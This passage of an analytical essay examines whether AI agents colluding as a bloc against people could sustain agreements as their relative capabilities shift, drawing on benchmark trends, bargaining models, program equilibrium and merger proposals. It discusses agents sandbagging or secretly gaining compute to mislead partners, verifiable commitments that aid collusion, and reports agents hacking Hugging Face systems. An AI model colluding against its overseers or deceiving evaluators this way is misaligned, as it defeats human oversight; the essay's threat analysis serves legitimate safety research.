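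A closer test would let agents set quotas, allow any of them to leave, and change one agent's costs partway through. In the 20-and-40 market, under grim trigger without payments, the fall in firm 1's cost raised the critical discount factor from 0.8 to 0.9, so agents with a discount factor of 0.85 should be able to collude before the change but not after it. If they kept colluding by paying each other or finding a harsher punishment, the fragility of cartels would be a poor guide to the fragility of AI blocs.

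## Whether rival AI agents would grow apart or catch up

The experiments above fixed each agent's strength before play began. In practice, companies keep releasing stronger models, and an agreed division becomes harder to maintain when some members of a bloc improve faster than others. Benchmark scores give a rough idea of how quickly gaps between models open and close, but they don't measure the agents in a bloc, which would run on those models with different budgets and access.

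### How long a model stays on top

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks each and a maximum of 98 days.

When a new model took the lead, it often came from the same company as the previous leader. By Epoch's scores, seven models led between August 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI made six of them, and Google made the other, Gemini 3 Pro, which led for 23 days. The table gives each company's best score on four dates.

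| Date | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | 150.5 | 153.4 | 146.9 |
| 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 153.4 | 149.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 155.1 | 155.6 |
| 9 June 2026 | 161.3 | 155.1 | 161.0 |

In under seven months, Google went from 3 points ahead of OpenAI to 6 behind, while Anthropic almost closed a gap of more than 6 points with the leader. Relative strength changed a good deal, even though one company led most of the time.

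Small leads in benchmark scores are unreliable. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by a point, but Epoch's later table reverses the order. The scores also shift when Epoch adds benchmarks and models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 2.7 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in a table from May, and the two are 6.2 points apart in the later one.

Models look even closer when people compare their answers directly and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that ratings based on these votes put Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 22 points of one another in March 2026. By the usual formula for these ratings, voters would prefer the top-rated company's model to the fourth's only about 53% of the time.

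### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model controls who uses it. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 index points behind the best closed ones. An earlier Epoch study put the lag at three months.

The four-month figure favors the open models, because it counts one as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. The six-month lag fits the 8-point gap better, since the top score rose at about 16 points a year between August 2025 and April 2026.

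In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, the strongest open model, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that might take a human expert 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

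By these measures, the lag in hacking has narrowed while the general lag has widened slightly. Both changes are small, and the methods differ, so they don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

The true gaps may be larger. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Companies also don't always release their strongest models.

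### Why followers catch up

A follower can reach a given level of skill with less computing power than the leader used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a follower six months behind needs about 58% as much as the leader did.

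Some of these savings spread through published research, and others through researchers who change employers. A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers. This method, called distillation, requires access to the stronger model, which its developer can restrict.

A company with enough money can also return to the leading group quickly. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which ranked fourth on another index with 52 points, according to R&D World. The joint leaders, from Google and OpenAI, had 57.

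### Why a leader might pull away

Computing power is the most obvious reason rival AI agents might grow apart. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates implying that doubling a model's training compute raises its score by about 4.5 points. A better model brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which train a better model. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is already at work inside AI companies.

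New training methods may also favour whoever has the most chips. One study found that training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A follower that could train only small models would lose about 3 more index points each year as a result. Most serious rivals train fairly large models, so they would lose less.

A developer can also hold back its strongest model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without releasing it to the public. In Anthropic's own tests, the model led on 17 of 18 benchmarks. Selected partners used it to find and fix software flaws before the public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Rankings based on public releases miss this kind of advantage while it lasts.

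Safety decisions can also change how AI developers rank. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic argues that if only one developer paused, it would simply change who leads.

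### Models that speed up their developer's research

The strongest argument for growing gaps is that a good model helps its developer build a better one. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is done by its own model, Claude. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that work counts as AI-led if the model does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The AI-led share of the work rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

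This is a large change in how the company works, but it doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If the AI-led 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 35% faster. The rest has probably sped up too, because people and models work together on most of it. The method also has weaknesses. Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to assess AI's work. Above all, the index covers only one company, and if rivals have automated as much, Anthropic has not gained on them.

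Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough to keep speeding up without more staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Better models raise research output, research makes training more efficient, and efficient training produces better models. Their condition is

(return to research) × (proportional rise in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1,

where 6.5 measures how strongly the index responds to training efficiency. They put the return to research at about 1, because training efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if each extra index point raises research effort by at least 15%.

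Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in productivity has been at most 9% per index point. They took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from using Claude in a survey, and spread it over the 16 index points that Claude gained after February 2025. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the speed-up in labour at about 1.55 times, which would be less than 3% per point.

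An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise, though. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine points, it would just meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The same condition helps to show whether a lead would grow. Suppose two developers have equal staff and chips and learn nothing from each other, but one trains models four times as efficiently. If a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up further gains by 0.5%, then by the time the leader's efficiency has quadrupled, it is only 1.8 times as efficient as the follower. If a 1% gain speeds up further gains by 1.5%, the leader is nine times as efficient by that point. Current estimates are in the range where leads shrink.

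A developer could still pull away without meeting the condition if it had more chips, or if its models helped its own research more than its rivals' models helped theirs. The estimates are therefore evidence against a runaway lead caused by AI research alone.

### What a better model is worth to a bloc member

A member with a weaker model can make up some of the difference by running more copies. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the research labour an AI system supplies depends on its skill and on the computing power used to run it. By the estimates they cite, one more index point is equivalent to about 16% to 35% more computing power, so the 8-point gap between closed and open models is equivalent to having 3 to 11 times as much computing power. The range is wide partly because it combines two older studies of different tasks.

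Copies of the same model have the same skill, but by this measure a copy with ten times the computing power supplies ten times the labour. Copies would also differ in their access, since one might run inside a bank and another in a public chat service. Equal skill therefore wouldn't guarantee equal claims on a bloc's gains.

More runs of a weaker model can't always make up for its lack of skill. Each run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack, and repeated attempts don't help with a step the model can't do.

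Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to what an agent could earn by leaving a bloc. A model that its developer keeps in-house might have the best scores but few outsiders to deal with. In the bargaining experiments, general skill rankings didn't reliably predict who got the larger share. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to appear first in tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, so a member could pull far ahead in those tasks without becoming a better negotiator.

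### Steady gaps, alternating leads and one member pulling away

Suppose two agents gain 100 a month as a bloc. The stronger would earn 50 a month and the weaker 20 if they dealt with people separately. As in the earlier example with three agents, people pay 100 once to the first member that exposes the bloc, and both agents have a monthly discount factor of 0.9.

If the gap stays the same, the stronger agent needs at least 55 and the weaker at least 28. An even split fails, but they can agree on 60–40 and keep it, because no shift in strength is coming and so the commitment problem doesn't arise. The steady lag of open models behind closed ones is closest to this case. The split can still fail if both agents improve at the same rate but the bloc's gain doesn't grow. If both outside options rose by 30%, the agents would need 68.5 and 33.4, which add up to more than 100.

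Agreed shares are easier to sustain when the lead alternates. If the two agents swap places every month, neither ever needs more than about 42, so an even split holds without revision. It would also hold if each lead lasted a year, when the most either needs is about 49, but not if each lasted two years, when the figure rises to about 53. The median top model keeps its place for seven weeks, well within this limit, but the limit applies to changes between members, not between models. OpenAI led almost continuously from August 2025, so agents built on its models might have stayed ahead for much longer than seven weeks.

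Alternation helps only if an agent can't make a temporary lead permanent. In the earlier example of two sides fighting over a prize, suppose one side's chance of winning swings between 0.4 and 0.6. An even split is then worth 5 to each side, as much as it could get by fighting at its best moment. If the chance swings between 0.4 and 0.8, no peaceful division works, because a side that fights while it is ahead can keep the prize for good. An agent that could sabotage its rivals during its seven weeks in the lead would have the same opportunity.

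The case where one member pulls ahead most resembles the United Arab Emirates in OPEC. The weaker agent needs 28 however strong its partner becomes, so the bloc can survive until the stronger agent's outside option reaches about 69. If that option starts at 50 and rises by 2 a month, revised shares could keep the bloc together for about nine months. If both agents can predict when that period will end, the bloc may collapse sooner, as a cartel can when its members know when their agreement will fail.

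AI agents could probably renegotiate far more often than ministers do, perhaps daily. Frequent talks would split a gradual shift in strength into small steps, making it less likely that any one step is fast enough to make a fight certain. But models improve in jumps. OpenAI's best score rose by 3.4 points on the day it released GPT-5.5 Pro, and more frequent talks would not have split that increase into smaller steps.

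Frequent talks also don't reduce the total size of a shift. In the fighting example, peace could survive a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 over four periods but not over three. If a period is one month, the rise must take more than about three months for peace to hold, whether the two sides meet monthly or daily.

The data to June 2026 don't show any developer pulling away in this sense, but they might not give much warning if one were about to. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. An agent inside the leading company might therefore learn before its partners that it was about to pull away, much as Dow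 knew how cheaply he could make bromine while his rivals still doubted it.

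## Proposed remedies when strength shifts among AI agents

An agent that expects to grow stronger relative to the others has little reason to accept its old share for long. The two agents in the last example gained 100 a month as a bloc. With outside options of 50 and 20, they needed at least 55 and 28 to stay. Revised shares could keep both in the bloc only until the stronger agent's outside option reached about 69. Some proposed remedies would help such a bloc agree on new shares in time. Others would raise that limit or slow the growth of the stronger agent's outside option.

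### Shares tied to measured strength

Instead of fixed shares, the agents could agree on a formula, such as giving each the minimum it needs plus half of the remainder. The stronger agent's share is then 50 plus 0.45 times the gap between the two outside options. It gets 63.5 when the gap is 30, and 68 when its outside option rises to 60 and the gap to 40. The agents don't have to renegotiate, but the limit on the stronger agent's outside option stays at 69, because the formula only changes how they divide the 100.

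The formula also rewards an agent for improving its outside option, even if the bloc gains nothing. Suppose each extra point costs 0.3 a month. If the other agent doesn't invest, a point earns 0.45, so both agents invest. If both add 10 points, each spends 3 a month and their shares don't change. Their minimum shares rise to 64 and 37, which add up to 101, so the bloc fails. A similar race among Norway's cement producers wasted money, but their agreement survived.

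Someone also has to measure each member's strength. OPEC+ hired outside consultants, and some members still disputed the results. A bloc working against people couldn't easily hire an auditor, so it would probably have to test its own members. An agent could raise its score by training on the test questions or secretly using extra computing power, or lower it by deliberately giving worse answers. A rising agent might prefer to look weak if its partners would otherwise act against it while they still could.

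*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that overseers need evidence of an agent's capabilities, not just verification of the hardware it runs on. The formula also requires each agent's outside option, which parties to a negotiation have an incentive to exaggerate, as Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

### Frequent renegotiation

Daily talks would let shares follow each change in strength, although they couldn't break a sudden jump into smaller steps. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers short-term deals between great powers. Its precedent is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. Short-term deals may be easier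 to sign, but whoever is stronger at the next review will get better terms. If both sides know this, they may race to strengthen their positions beforehand, and the original deal may break down.

Renegotiation also discourages members from investing in the bloc. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple case in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. A seller could spend $8,000 adapting a machine for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but not to anyone else. Under one contract, the buyer could buy at $15,000 or not at all. It would pay that only for an adapted machine, so adapting earned the seller $7,000. Under another contract, the buyer could also decline and offer its own price. Once the seller had paid for the work, it would be better off accepting almost any offer than making no sale.

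Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played both roles. The sellers adapted the machine in all 288 games with the binding contract and in none of the 288 with the renegotiable one. In an earlier experiment with people, 67% of pairs invested under the renegotiable contract and 42% invested with no contract. Removing the instruction to maximise profit didn't change how often the agents invested.

A weaker agent that retrained itself for work only its bloc needed would face the same problem. At the next talks, its partner could push it down to 28, however much the retraining had cost. The prospect of future dealings might protect the weaker agent, but these one-off games didn't test that.

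### Payments and shared improvements

In the earlier example of two sides fighting over a prize, the rising side could keep the peace by paying the declining side in advance or by limiting its own growth. An AI agent could do both at once by handing over some of its chips, but this works only if the declining side can't immediately use them to win a fight.

Members could also share improvements. Suppose a new training method would let the stronger agent earn 75 outside the bloc if it alone had the method. The bloc would fail, because the two agents would need 77.5 and 28 to stay, more than the 100 available. If both had the method, they would compete for the same customers and might earn only 40 each outside. Each would then need 46, and the bloc would hold. But the discoverer would get at most 54 after sharing, so it would rather leave with its discovery. Members could agree to share before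 anyone makes the discovery, as firms can, but they would still need some way to enforce the promise.

Forethought suggests that two powers could grow in proportion, with each retaliating if the other grew too fast. This works only if each can observe the other's growth, neither can win with a single breach, and both care enough about the future. The American and Soviet arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections to observe the other side, but AI progress may be much easier to hide than missiles. For a bloc, proportional growth also works only if the joint gain grows as fast as what its members could get outside it.

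Experiments suggest that payments help AI agents cooperate when someone else enforces them. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language models played four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. Without any help, the models got 7% of the possible gain from cooperating. When they could agree on contracts with payments that depended on each player's actions, they got 80%. When they played the same partner repeatedly, they got 59%. When the researchers simulated users switching to the models that earned most, the figure for contracts rose to almost 100%.

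The contracts divided the gain unevenly. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone is selfish and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the most successful model averaged 1.14 and the least successful 0.45. The players proposed and voted on the contracts, and the experiment automatically carried out the winning one. Tewolde and colleagues also note that players often can't transfer what they value. Extra computing power, for example, is worth little to an agent that only wants to keep its goals unchanged.

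Agents do worse when they have to manage more of the contract themselves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that language-model agents performed poorly when their positions were unequal. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents broke contracts when doing so benefited them. Instructing them not to break contracts reduced breaches but often substantially worsened their results. The paper concludes that reliable contracts will probably need real institutional incentives, but a bloc acting against people can't take its members to court.

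### Commitments that others can check

If both agents could prove that they wouldn't betray the bloc, it could last until the stronger one's outside option reached 80 instead of 69. With that option rising by 2 a month, the bloc could last 15 months instead of about nine.

In 2004, Tennenholtz showed how such proofs could support cooperation, in a theory he called program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes two such programs for a one-off game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. One, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, neither has a reason to switch, because switching would lose the other's cooperation. But even a trivial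 difference between the two programs' code stops them from cooperating.

The other program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it can find a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies can cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of it existed, both copies would find it and cooperate, which satisfies the theorem's condition, so the proof exists. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that a version of this argument works for programs with a limited search, provided the limit is high enough.

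Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to programs that have only partial information about each other, such as that they come from the same company. In their simulations, more information led to more cooperation. They treat this as a warning because some safety methods rely on AI agents checking one another. They suggest that limiting what the agents can learn about each other might stop them from colluding.

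These methods work much less well in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that read and adapted to an opponent's code, but these were short scripts. A language model's own behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can yet use them to prove how it will act.

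Secure hardware can prove which code ran, but according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this doesn't help someone who can't see the code and so doesn't know what it does. A cryptographic proof can show that a program has some property without revealing the program, but not that the other agent is running it. An audit tied to the code's digital fingerprint could link the property to the code the agent is running. *VET Your Agent* (2025) found that cryptographic proofs for large models were still prohibitively expensive to produce, and that secure hardware suits agents that run openly available models locally.

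*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a gatekeeper program, the Airlock, that allows an action only after checking a proof that it meets the contract. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on understanding the agent, and it covers even malicious agents. Both sides must trust whoever runs the Airlock. The Airlock can only block actions that pass through it, so a bloc member could still expose its partners by some other route. The paper covers only one agent under one contract.

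None of these methods stops a developer from replacing the agent. The old model's commitment doesn't bind its replacement unless the developer carries it over, and the replacement is the model most likely to bargain for better terms.

Agents that share a goal may not need any of these tools. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 ended their own runs to get information for others.

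### A merged successor

A merger replaces two agents with one successor system rather than binding them to a deal. In Dai's 2008 proposal, two AI systems build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then give it all their information and assets. After that, neither has a separate interest to pursue, so later changes in strength can't lead them to renegotiate. Each has to check the successor only once, while it is being built, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI system runs. The two could also design the successor to act for only one of them if the other failed to hand over its assets.

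The alternative is for each system to rewrite itself to pursue the shared goal. Dai thought they might then need a trusted third party to check the changes, but there would be no third party once only two groups were left.

Dai soon found cases in which two sensible agents would refuse to merge. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), two AI systems have different guesses at the combination of a safe, and each is 90% sure of its own. Trying a guess costs a dollar, which is worth 2 to its owner if kept, and the contents of the safe are worth 3. Separately, each would try its guess, because the expected value of 2.7 is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe closed.

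Critch solves this by having the successor use each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party. He also proves that fixed weights are inefficient when the parties' beliefs differ. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the same example of two people sharing a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If a robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 27.

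In general, an efficient successor multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the successor then observes. Desai, Critch and Russell published a version of this result in 2018. For example, two parties might start at 50:50 and assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to an event. If it occurs, their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or two thirds and one third of the total. If it doesn't, they become 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or a quarter and three quarters. Each party expects, by its own beliefs, to end up with about 58% of the weight, so both prefer this to a fixed 50:50 split.

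This rule gives more weight to the party that predicts more accurately, regardless of strength. If both parties had given the event a probability of 0.8, the weights would have stayed at 50:50, however much the event strengthened one of them. Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and how the successor will behave. He leaves outside options for later work, so his theorem alone doesn't determine which starting weights the parties would accept.

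Building the successor raises the same difficulties as checking an existing agent. Sceptics of easy AI coordination have also objected that the two agents may have no explicit goals to average. If the stronger agent did most of the building, the weaker one might miss a hidden flaw that favoured its partner. The agents would also need enough computing power for a large training run, which people might notice.

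### Whether a rising member would sign today

A successor that both sides can verify solves the commitment problem. In the fighting example, it could lock in the 60–40 split that both sides preferred to a fight. But the rising side accepts its 40%, worth 4, only because the declining side would otherwise attack. If the declining side can't attack, the rising side can wait until its threat to fight is worth 7. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 today, so the rising side would refuse anything less.

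Usually neither side knows how far the other will rise. Suppose A and B can gain 100 in total from merging. If they wait a year, A will get 80 if it has pulled ahead and 40 if it hasn't. Waiting also wastes 10% of the gain. If q is the chance that A pulls ahead, A will sign today for a share of at least

0.9 × (80q + 40(1 − q)).

| Chance that A pulls ahead | A's expected share next year | Least A accepts today | Least B accepts today |
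|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 50% | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| 75% | 70 | 63 | 27 |
| 100% | 80 | 72 | 18 |

A rejects an even split if its chance is above about 39%. But the minimum shares the two sides will accept always add up to 90, so some split suits both, as long as it reflects the strength they expect A to have.

A bigger obstacle is that A and B may disagree about the chance that A pulls ahead. If A puts it at 75% and B at 25%, A needs 63 and B needs 45, which total more than 100, so no fixed split works. They could still agree to give A a weight of 80 if it pulls ahead and 40 if it doesn't. A would then expect 70 for itself, and B would expect 50 for itself. But A no longer exists as a separate agent after the merger, so nobody can observe whether it would have pulled ahead. The weights would have to depend on something the successor could still check, such as whether a research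 method that A was relying on turns out to work.

Forethought argues that even a leader should sign early. In its example, the United States and China compete for 10,000 units of resources, and the loser keeps one unit. Each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets. At even odds, each would accept 100 units instead of the gamble, so a deal leaves a surplus of 9,800 to divide. At 90–10 the surplus is 6,016, and at 99–1 it is 879. The surplus is likely to shrink as the odds change, so the weaker side can offer the leader extra to sign now.

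The gain from signing early is much smaller than these figures suggest if the two would sign later anyway. Suppose the leader's chance is 80% now and will soon be either 70% or 90%, with equal odds. The expected surplus falls by about 720, but the two would still have 10,000 to divide. If they always split the surplus equally, the leader would get about 5,790 by signing now and could expect about 6,090 by waiting. The weaker side would get about 4,210 now and could expect about 3,760 by waiting. The weaker side could pay the leader 300 to sign now and still come out ahead, but the total gain would be only about 150. A small disagreement about the odds could outweigh that, so early signing depends more on what a delay would destroy, for example through a fight.

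### When people are part of the deal

Many of these tools would also help people and AI agents keep agreements with each other, which would make a bloc against people less stable. Suppose the two agents in the first example thought there was only a 50% chance that people would honour their offers. They would then need shares of only 27.5 and 14 to stay in the bloc. If people could make their promises fully credible, the minimums would return to 55 and 28, and the bloc would have much less to spare when one member's strength changed.

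*Proof-Carrying Contracts* would allow such a promise for some kinds of work. The Airlock could hold a payment until the agent proved it had finished the job, then release the money without asking the client again. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying an AI system for safety work by donating to a foundation that serves its interests. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until people could judge whether the system had kept its side of the deal. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib argues for such deals: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

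Merging is harder for people, who can't hand themselves over to a successor, but they can jointly own an AI system. Critch originally had in mind two nations sharing one powerful system instead of racing to build their own. Forethought similarly suggests that the United States and China could build a joint AI-run force to enforce a treaty. The country that expected to pull ahead would face the same calculation.

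Sharing information about agents can help or harm people, depending on who receives it. An agent is easier to trust with a contract when its owner and customers can inspect it, but giving other agents the same access could help them collude.
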